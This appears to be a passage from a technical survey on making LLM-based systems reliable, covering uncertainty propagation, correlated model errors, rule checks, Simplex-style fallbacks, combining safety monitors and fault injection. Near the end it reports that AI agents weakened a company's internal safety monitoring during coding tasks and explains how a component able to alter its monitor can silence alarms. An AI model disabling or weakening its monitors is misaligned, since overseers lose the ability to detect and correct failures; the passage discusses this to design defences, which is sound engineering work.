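Even if a system records a score at every step, each score may not reflect uncertainty from earlier steps. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from methods that pass a signal from one step to the next and update it along the way. A system that tries several lines of reasoning can also merge their results, giving more weight to those with higher confidence.

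Several methods combine the uncertainty of individual steps. SAUP, described in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), weights each step according to its context. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separates the current step's own uncertainty from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps, as in the eye example. TRACER (2026) emphasises the riskiest episodes, because an average over a long task can hide one bad step. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) feeds confidence estimates from each stage of a document-search system into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that tracks how uncertainty accumulates.

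These methods estimate how risky a result is, but not how the answer should change when new evidence arrives. AUQ, also from 2026, stores the agent's confidence and explanations and prompts the agent to reconsider before it acts. This takes extra computation, and the stored explanations can become outdated.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, developed a method that passes on the candidate answers themselves. Each candidate carries a weight and a summary of the model's internal state. In its simplest form, the update is

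*w*_i(new) ∝ *w*_i(old) · e^(*ρ*_i)

where *w*_i is the weight of candidate *i*, and *ρ*_i is a number that a small trained network computes from the new evidence. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose the eye specialist gives "mild" a weight of 0.6 and "moderate" 0.4, and the patient then says her sight has recently become blurred. If the network assigns a *ρ* of 0 to "mild" and 1 to "moderate", multiplying each weight by *e*^*ρ* gives 0.6 for "mild" and 0.4 × 2.718 ≈ 1.09 for "moderate". After rescaling, "moderate" leads by 64% to 36%. If the specialist had given only "mild", the weight of "moderate" would have been zero, and this formula could not have raised it, whatever the evidence.

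Shi and colleagues tested LProp on four question-answering benchmarks with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One step formed candidate answers from private evidence, and later steps received the candidates and new public evidence. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, LProp separated right from wrong final answers better than SAUP, TRACER, AUQ and UProp, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85. It also gave the best answers in all eight and used on average 61% fewer tokens than AUQ. LProp recovered fewer errors when it passed on the candidates' probabilities without the internal summaries.

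LProp needs access to a model's internal states, and engineers have to fit it separately to each model. This is a serious obstacle in a hybrid system, where the eye specialist is an image classifier and the general model may be an online service that returns only text. Neither model could use the other's internal summaries without further training.

More simply, the specialist could pass on the probability it assigns to each grade. But the general model might ignore those too, since reliability labels changed the models' behaviour so little. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a calibrated risk estimate doesn't determine what a system should do. The medical service could therefore leave the decision to an ordinary program, which compares the specialist's calibrated probability with a fixed threshold and sends doubtful cases to a nurse before the general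 model reads them.

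## Comparing answers and testing results against rules

A threshold on a specialist's own probability can't catch a wrong answer to which the specialist assigns a high probability. A system can get other evidence by giving another component the same question or by testing the result against a rule.

### What disagreement reveals

Suppose the invented medical service adds a second eye specialist, and each one decides only whether a photograph shows damage. Each is wrong on 10% of pictures. Because there are only two possible answers, the specialists disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, their answers match and comparing them raises no alarm.

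Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often both are wrong:

*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] · √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and both specialists are wrong on 1% of pictures, so the second is right in 90% of the first one's errors. If *ρ* is 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of pictures, and the second is right in 45% of the first one's errors. The table shows the effect on 3,000 pictures.

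| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong, second right (alarm) | 270 | 135 |
| First right, second wrong (alarm) | 270 | 135 |
| Both wrong (no alarm) | 30 | 165 |
| Both right (no alarm) | 2,430 | 2,565 |

The first specialist was right in half of the alarms, so a disagreement shows that a specialist is wrong but not which one. The system still needs a fallback to resolve the disagreement.

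Two specialists that are both wrong can still disagree if the question has more than two possible answers. For a retina with moderate damage, one might return "none or mild" and the other "severe". In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 language models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. If 60% of the 165 wrong pairs in the table also gave the same wrong answer, the other 66 would disagree, and the alarms would cover 201 of the first specialist's 300 errors instead of 135.

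Free text is harder to compare because two correct replies can use different words. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids the comparison by measuring how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model. This can flag an answer that the first model gave with full confidence, but it would miss a misconception that both models share.

### Independently written programs

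In N-version programming, which predates language models, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

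Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. They warned that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not reject it.

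Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them if the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared across different agents and programming languages.

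Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one poor program, which any two better ones could outvote.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, reports more modest results across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share dropped to 24% when all five came from the same model, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a second answer would be most useful.

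### How far language models share errors

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

The effect on a panel can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, 0.39, into a number of independent votes:

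*n*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong at once. The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions with official answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a vote among them was right on only 84%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

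Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, so neither voting nor routing could have recovered the correct answer to those. A statistical model fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

How much two models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, far above the 0.1–0.3 typical of human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 other tasks, while eight weaker models had almost identical error patterns. A pair that works well as a cross-check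 for one kind of question may therefore be nearly useless for another, so engineers have to measure the overlap on their own labelled cases.

### Making components more independent

Buying the second model from another company is the easiest step but often achieves little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text, adapt the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share didn't fall at all. Overall, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's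 errors.

Making the second component more accurate can help more than making its errors less correlated with the first's. In the example with two eye specialists, the second exposes 45% of the first's errors when the correlation is 0.5. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 raises that share to 54%, while keeping it at 0.5 and halving the second specialist's error rate raises the share to 62%.

Components can also fail together because they share inputs and instructions. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 company reports for numerical limits in loan agreements. All four read the same passages, typically about 12% of a document, which fixed keyword rules had selected. Of the reports in which all four models found no limit, about one in twenty contained one. Gun traced all 16 misses found in a sample to shared rules, such as the choice of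 passages and the wording of the prompt. Similarly, if the medical service cropped every photograph before passing it to both eye specialists, neither could see a bleed near the edge.

Independence is more plausible when components differ in what they observe or how they work. Using different training data helps if different doctors labelled it, since models trained on the same labels learn the same oversights. One component could also use a different method, such as counting dark spots by fixed rules. It would still make mistakes, but it would not have learned a trained model's errors. A different sensor helps more. A scan that measures the thickness of the retina doesn't depend on the colours in a photograph, so a camera fault would not affect both results. Even then, a cloudy lens in the patient's eye could spoil both measurements.

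### Formats, units and ranges

A rule can reject a result without comparing it to another answer. The simplest rules check the result's form. A format check can confirm that the grade in the eye specialist's record is one of the three permitted values, but it accepts "none or mild" regardless of the retina's condition.

A unit check confirms that a quantity is the right kind, for example that a dose is a mass and not a volume. It would accept both 100 micrograms and 100 milligrams of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, although the second is a thousand times a common dose. A range limit would catch that error but would accept 150 micrograms for a patient who needs 50.

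Such checks can also discard correct results. Gun's system counted only loan limits that it could read as numbers, so it ignored limits that the agreement stated as formulas. A result that fails a format check should therefore go to the fallback, because dropping it silently would hide the problem.

### Conservation and consistency

Physical systems offer stronger rules. Conservation laws require that quantities such as mass and energy balance:

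|inflow − outflow − change in storage| ≤ tolerance

Suppose a trained model predicts how water divides between two branches at a pipe junction. The junction stores no water, so the outflows must add up to the inflow. If 10 litres a second enter and the model predicts outflows of 6 and 3, the prediction must be wrong. If the true outflows are 6 and 4, a prediction of 7 and 3 is also wrong, but it passes the check because it adds up to 10. The check also lets small violations through because it has a tolerance for measurement error.

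A check for consistency over time compares each new result with earlier ones. If the eye specialist grades a retina "severe" in March and "none or mild" in April, without treatment in between, at least one reading is probably wrong. The check misses repeated errors, such as overlooking the same bleeds at every visit, and may raise a false alarm when a patient's sight changes suddenly.

Logic allows a similar check on language models. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both has certainly made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. A model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so it passes. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted,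 depending on the dataset. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would make the check less useful, because more of its remaining errors would be consistent.

### Running code against tests

When a specialist writes code, the system can run it on inputs with known outputs. Passing certifies that the code was right on those inputs. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed 200 tests, yet the worst of them later failed 9,656 times in a million. A program with that failure rate has a chance of

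(1 − 0.009656)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

of passing 200 random tests, or about one in seven. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, and each further factor of ten in reliability takes ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They reached the same conclusion for systems with several versions, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

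Random tests also provide little evidence about inputs that the test generator never produces, and someone has to supply the expected outputs. Some engineers proposed generating these with less effort by running two versions and accepting any output that both returned, but then any mistake the versions share becomes an expected output.

### What a checked proof establishes

A formal proof covers every input its statement describes, including those nobody has tested. In the proof-checking language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step. Users can also export a proof and check it independently, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms.

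The statement may still differ from the one its author intended. Suppose the service wants to prove that one daily limit for a drug is safe for every patient. A model might formalise this as "for every patient, there is a safe daily limit". The words are nearly the same, but the second statement allows a different limit for each patient and is much easier to prove. Lean would accept the proof, even though a single limit could still harm someone.

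In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) collected 2,183 pairs of ordinary-language and formal mathematical statements, some with deliberate errors such as a missing condition or a changed order of "for every" and "there is". Checking that the formal statement was well formed caught 41% of the faulty ones, and a language model acting as judge caught 63%. Their method works out what the formal statement implies and what would imply it, then compares both with what the original should imply. It caught 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

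A simpler safeguard is to compare the original statement with its formal version clause by clause. *AIProver* (2026) instructs a model to find the part of the formal statement that expresses each clause of the original, then look for anything extra, such as an added assumption or a fixed value where the original covers all values. An added assumption can make a theorem easier to prove while excluding the cases that someone cares about.

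A reader who knows only that Lean accepted a proof cannot tell exactly which statement was proved, even when the result is famous. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026), it establishes statements C and D of the official problem. Those statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid, so the proof does not cover a fluid without one.

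Proofs about software have the same limit. Engineers could prove that the drug program raises a warning for every pair of medicines in its table, but the proof would not show that the table is complete.

### The Simplex architecture

A failed check is useful only if the system has something safer to do. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the aircraft disconnected the system, since the crew could land without it. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

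The Simplex architecture extends this idea to a controller that nobody can fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The high-performance controller can be a neural network, because safety depends on the other two parts.

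The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a delivery robot travels towards a wall at its top speed of 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

*v*² / (2*a*) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another metre between checks. The monitor must therefore override the neural network and apply the brakes at 11 metres from the wall. It doesn't need to determine why the network is driving towards the wall, or whether it would have turned in time.

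Fighter aircraft use the same principle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents collisions with the ground. Its safe controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

Later versions relax some of the original requirements. In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control forever once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after unsafe behaviour. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. In simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, these checks prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe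 commands.

*GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to a hybrid system for engineering and operations. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and validated programs, such as one that calculates how to avoid other aircraft, are the safe alternative.

### When nobody can define "unsafe"

All of these systems can measure how close they are to danger. The robot's monitor needs only a speed and a distance, and engineers can write down in advance which combinations are unsafe. Many language tasks have no such measurements. The sentence "Your next scan is due in a year" is safe for one patient and dangerous for another, depending on the state of the patient's retina, which the sentence doesn't describe. To tell the two cases apart reliably, a monitor would have to do the eye specialist's task itself.

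Language tasks often also lack a safe controller. No simple, verified program can write a correct reply to every medical question. The service can refuse to answer, but a refusal isn't always safe in the way a red signal is. A patient who has suddenly lost part of her sight needs to hear that it is urgent, and a refusal might lead her to wait.

The pattern still suits the parts of a language system's work that engineers can describe exactly. A rules engine in the medical service could block any dose above a fixed limit, or any message that reports "no damage" for a photograph the eye specialist marked as ungradable. It could then pass the case to a nurse. But neither rule would block a reply that repeats the specialist's wrong grade for a clear photograph.

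## Combining monitors and testing them with injected faults

Every monitor misses some kinds of failure, so engineers often run several together. The combination catches more failures than any one of them, but it also raises more false alarms.

### The arithmetic of two monitors

Suppose 200 of the invented medical service's 10,000 daily requests fail. A monitor that catches 80% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate raises 0.80 × 200 = 160 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,800 = 490 false ones, so about one alarm in four is correct.

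Engineers then add a second monitor of the same quality, whose alarms are independent of the first's, and send a request to a nurse if either one fires. A failure now escapes only if both monitors miss it, and a correct result gets through only if both accept it:

detection rate = 1 − 0.20² = 0.96

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
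|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Alarm if either fires | 192 | 956 | 17% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 128 | 25 | 84% |

With the "either" rule, the second monitor catches 32 more failures and adds about 466 false alarms. Nurses review nearly 16 more requests for each extra failure caught, which is worthwhile only if a missed failure does at least 16 times as much harm as an extra review. Requiring both alarms makes sense when responding is burdensome, such as waking a doctor at night, but it misses 72 failures.

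In practice, monitors are rarely independent. If two monitors both use the eye specialist's internal features, they may miss the same failures, and in the worst case the pair catches no more than the original 160. If each monitor catches the failures the other misses, the pair could catch all 200.

### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for comparing monitors. Engineers score each outcome separately for safety and for progress on the task, then average each score over a test set.

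- Safety gain is the amount by which the monitor raises the average safety score.
- Residual hazard is the remaining gap between that score and the score of a system whose model is always right.
- Availability cost is the amount by which the monitor lowers the average task score.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. Safety gain can be negative, because a false alarm can do harm. For example, a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind.

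The measures become shares of all cases if every answer is either right or wrong and a false alarm reduces only availability. The single monitor in the medical service then has a safety gain of 1.6% (160 of 10,000 requests), a residual hazard of 0.4% and an availability cost of 4.9%.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test three monitors on the runway-detection software described earlier. The software uses a small neural network that draws a box around the runway. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, drew an extra box or placed the box too inaccurately. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images without added corruption.

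The monitors ran in series. The first checked the operating conditions against the six limits on the aircraft's position and tilt. The second compared the input image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with their usual ranges. The last checked the model's behaviour. The researchers recorded the network's final-layer values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and stored the range of each group. The monitor raised an alarm if a new detection's values fell outside every group's range.

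In the table, the middle three columns are shares of all images. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images the system accepts.

| Monitors | Wrong, rejected (safety gain) | Wrong, accepted (residual hazard) | Correct, rejected (availability cost) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
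| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors nearly halved the share of images with an accepted error, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But most of that reduction came from accepting fewer images. The system rejected 9.7% + 31.1% = 40.8% of them, and the error rate among the rest was

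0.105 / 0.592 ≈ 17.7%

An aircraft relying on an accepted image would therefore get a wrong runway position almost as often as it would without monitors. Rejecting 40.8% of images at random would have removed about 8.2 percentage points of error (0.408 × 20.2), compared with 9.7 points for the monitors.

The behaviour check was the most selective. It rejected 10.6% of images and reduced error by 4.0 points, nearly twice the 2.1 points expected from random rejection. Adding the input check to the other two monitors made the system reject another 13.1% of images, but the system was wrong on only about 18% of those. Its error rate on the images it was already accepting was roughly the same, so the input check did no better than chance at this stage.

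Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, since their separate gains nearly add up when combined. For instance, the conditions and behaviour checks removed 4.6 and 4.0 points separately and 7.4 together. This is weak evidence, because the gains from monitors that rejected images at random would also nearly add up.

The conditions check is easier to justify, because developers have little reason to trust even a correct answer outside the design domain. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems.

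### Corrupted images

The input check looked much more useful on corrupted images. The researchers applied five effects (extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise) at three strengths each to all 2,212 images. The recorded position and tilt stayed the same, so the conditions check could not detect the change, and the researchers tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results for the input check.

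| Corruption | Network wrong | Images rejected by the input check | Wrong images accepted, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% |
| Slight frosted blur | 27.2% | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% |

The check removed every error on noisy images because it rejected practically all of them, including the 68% of slightly noisy images that the network had read correctly. It was detecting the noise rather than the network's mistakes. With slight and medium blur that imitates frosted glass, it rejected about as many images as it had without any corruption.

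Rejecting every image is sensible if a camera is broken. Suppose a tenth of the images have heavy noise and the rest are like the original test set. Without a monitor, 26.3% of answers would be wrong. The input check would reject all the noisy images and about a fifth of the others, and 19.9% of answers on the accepted images would be wrong. The check is therefore more useful in a system whose cameras often fail.

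The behaviour check had the opposite weakness. With heavy noise, it rejected 13.2% of images and removed 4.7 points of error, less than half of what random rejection would have removed. Dario and colleagues suggest that corruption disturbs the behaviour check because the check depends on the network's internal values. Another possible reason is that it examines only the boxes the network draws, so it has little to check when the network finds no runway. They recommend running the input check first, so that the behaviour check receives only images that look normal.

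### Testing on whole domains held back

Engineers can easily overestimate a monitor if they test it on data too similar to its training data. Pictures of one runway resemble each other so closely that a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Dario and colleagues therefore kept all images of each runway in the same set. They trained the network on 22 runways, used five others for development and tested it on 79 new ones.

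The medical service could do the same with clinics. If it has pictures from five clinics, engineers can fit the monitor on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each clinic has been the test once. The worst result is as important as the average, because the next clinic may resemble the one where the monitor did worst. Engineers should also count this as five test cases, even if each clinic supplies thousands of pictures, because pictures from one clinic share its camera and its patients.

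Holding back a clinic tests only the differences between clinics. If all five use the same camera, the test provides no evidence about a different camera. Similarly, the 79 test runways were new, but every image was synthetic. The researchers left out the collection's real footage because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. Guerin and colleagues point out that a monitor's results apply to the model and operating conditions tested, and may not carry over to others.

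### Injecting faults

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test set, so engineers use fault injection: they cause a fault deliberately and observe how the rest of the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to wait for in a live system, whereas engineers can repeat an injected fault as often as they like. Engineers have long used the method to test hardware and software. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the use of fault injection in live services, known as chaos engineering, to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that deliberately caused failures.

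The table gives five faults that engineers could inject into the medical service, along with the response they should expect.

| Component | Injected fault | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Intake program | Deletes the camera model from the record | The conditions check rejects the picture |
| Router | Sends an eyelid photograph to the eye specialist | The input check rejects the picture |
| Eye specialist | Returns "none or mild" instead of "severe", in the correct format | A second eye specialist disagrees |
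| Drug program | Stops responding | The request goes to a nurse after a set time |
| General model | Writes "no damage" for an ungradable picture | A rule blocks the reply |

Engineers also have to run the same requests without the faults. Otherwise a monitor that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score, and Kraishan's agents, which objected to a quarter of correct results, would look better than they are. Injected faults must not reach real patients. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected response with a header, so that engineers can distinguish it from a real fault in the logs. The tool is intended for test environments before release.

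Fault injection can also reveal a monitor that has stopped working. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system with 827 automated checks. Because of a mismatched field name, 67 of them had been running empty code for months and reporting success every time. A deliberate violation exposed the problem when it failed to trigger a new check. The developers now test each new check by breaking what it is supposed to protect, confirming that the check fires, and undoing the damage.

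Such tests mainly cover problems that someone has already imagined. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, while checks added afterwards would largely block 13 from recurring. In 12 of the 15, the cause was a type of problem that no check covered. People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of its silent failures. These figures come from a single system with one human operator, so they may not apply elsewhere.

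### What a perfect score proves

Suppose engineers inject 60 faults and the monitors catch all of them. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After *n* tests without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. With 200 failures a day, a miss rate of 5% would let ten through.

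Wu reports that the assistant's checks caught all 16 faults in one exercise. With so few faults, the miss rate could still have been about 17%, even if they had been a random sample. They were not random, because ten replayed known incidents and six targeted suspected weaknesses. The checks also caught all 16 only after the developers had added new checks in response to the exercise.

The rule of three covers only the kinds of faults that engineers inject, and real errors can be much harder to catch. In the earlier example with two eye specialists, each was wrong on 10% of 3,000 pictures, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. Suppose engineers pick pictures that the first specialist read correctly and reverse its answers. The second specialist is right on 2,565 of those 2,700 pictures, so comparing the answers would expose 95% of the injected errors. But it would expose only 45%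 of the first specialist's real errors, because those tend to occur on pictures difficult for both.

### Responding to the fault or to the failure

A fault doesn't always cause a failure, and a monitor can detect a fault without detecting whether it did any harm. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with language-model agents that handled simulated airline bookings and shop orders. They injected four kinds of false information and had people label 120 of the resulting runs by whether the agent relied on that information. They then compared several automated checks with those labels and included another 40 runs without faults.

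A program that checked the format of tool results caught none of the runs in which an agent relied on false information. Another check, which used rules derived from normal database records, caught 84% of those runs and raised no alarms on the 40 runs without faults. However, it also flagged 29 of the 32 runs in which the agent received false information but did not rely on it. Like the input check with noisy runway images, it detected the disturbance rather than the mistake. A test with only clean runs and harmful faults would not have revealed this, so engineers should also include faults that the system handles correctly.

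They also need to know whether the evidence against a false result was available in time. In one of the faults that He and colleagues injected, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking but left the booking as it was. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again. In 101 of 141 runs, it treated the change as complete:

- In 57 runs, it never saw the unchanged booking.
- In 27 runs, it saw the unchanged booking only after relying on the false report.
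- In 17 runs, it had already seen the unchanged booking.

Only the last 17 runs show an agent relying on a false report despite having contrary evidence. In the other 84, the agent had not checked in time, so the system could require it to reread the booking before replying. When a cue to reread the booking was removed from the prompt, the number of runs in which agents relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

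### Measured effects of common safeguards

Paul and Nandy, whose study provided the earlier figure on silent failures, sorted 150 production incidents into 23 types of failure in five categories: retrieving information, generating text, using tools, coordinating steps (orchestration) and connecting components (integration). In one incident, engineers rebuilt a search index, which changed how the system measured similarity between texts. The search component began to return irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote confident wrong answers from them. The system's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, but every component passed its own health checks, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

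The researchers then injected faults into a system with six components to measure how much common safeguards help.

| Safeguard | What it does | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing | 89% less spread of errors between components |
| Output quality gate | Checks an answer before the user receives it | Catches 73% of silent declines in quality |
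| Component isolation | Limits what one failing component can affect | 64% less of the system affected |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that a circuit breaker is better than an output gate. The two also depend on each other. A circuit breaker has to detect that a component is failing, which is easy if the eye specialist stops responding but not if it fails silently. Engineers could therefore have the breaker count the gate's alarms. If the gate normally flags three of every 50 eye results and suddenly flags ten, the breaker could send all eye photographs to nurses until someone finds the cause.

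Paul and Nandy also found that no single safeguard shortened recovery time by more than 40%, while systems with three or more recovered 71% faster than systems with unstructured monitoring. Teams that install several safeguards may also be better at repairs, which could explain part of that difference.

The incidents came from open-source projects and companies' anonymised records, so their mix depends on what people noticed and wrote down. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which classifies 1,196 failures reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, warns that such counts reflect which failures are visible in a source, not how common they are. Silent failures are probably underrepresented in any such collection because people can't report failures they haven't noticed.

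### Keeping monitors separate from what they monitor

A component that can change its monitor can stop the alarms without fixing the problem, and engineers cannot distinguish the resulting lack of alarms from normal operation. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

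A component can also disable part of a system by accident. In the assistant that Wu studied, an agent saved its notes on a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the surrounding software used as a control setting. Any text in the file made the model answer with a short status code when nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code before delivery, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. The developers then blocked agents from writing to such files.

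Alarms also need a route that doesn't pass through the component they report on. When the assistant's message gateway was down for nine hours, none of the three alarms reached the operator. A night-time filter blocked one, another only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart program reported success without checking that the gateway worked. The developers then moved alarms about the gateway to a separate channel.

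In the medical service, engineers could run the monitors under an account that the general model cannot access, and give the monitors copies of each component's output that no other component can edit. Every hour, the engineers could also submit a photograph of a sore throat, labelled as a test, and have an independent program call an engineer if the expected alarm does not arrive.

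## Detecting decline over time without knowing the correct answers

Suppose the eye specialist in the invented medical service misread 5% of pictures last year and misreads 10% now. A monitor that judges one request at a time can miss this decline, so engineers have to compare many recent requests with many older ones. They usually do this without the correct answers, which can take a year to arrive.

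### Three types of distribution shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what changes. Let *x* be an input and *y* its correct answer.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the eye specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p*(*x*), the mix of inputs | *p*(*y* given *x*), the correct answer for a given input | A clinic buys a new camera |
| Label shift | *p*(*y*), how often each answer is correct | *p*(*x* given *y*), what pictures with a given answer look like | A hospital starts referring patients with advanced diabetes |
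| Concept shift | *p*(*y* given *x*) | *p*(*x*) | Doctors adopt a new grading guideline |

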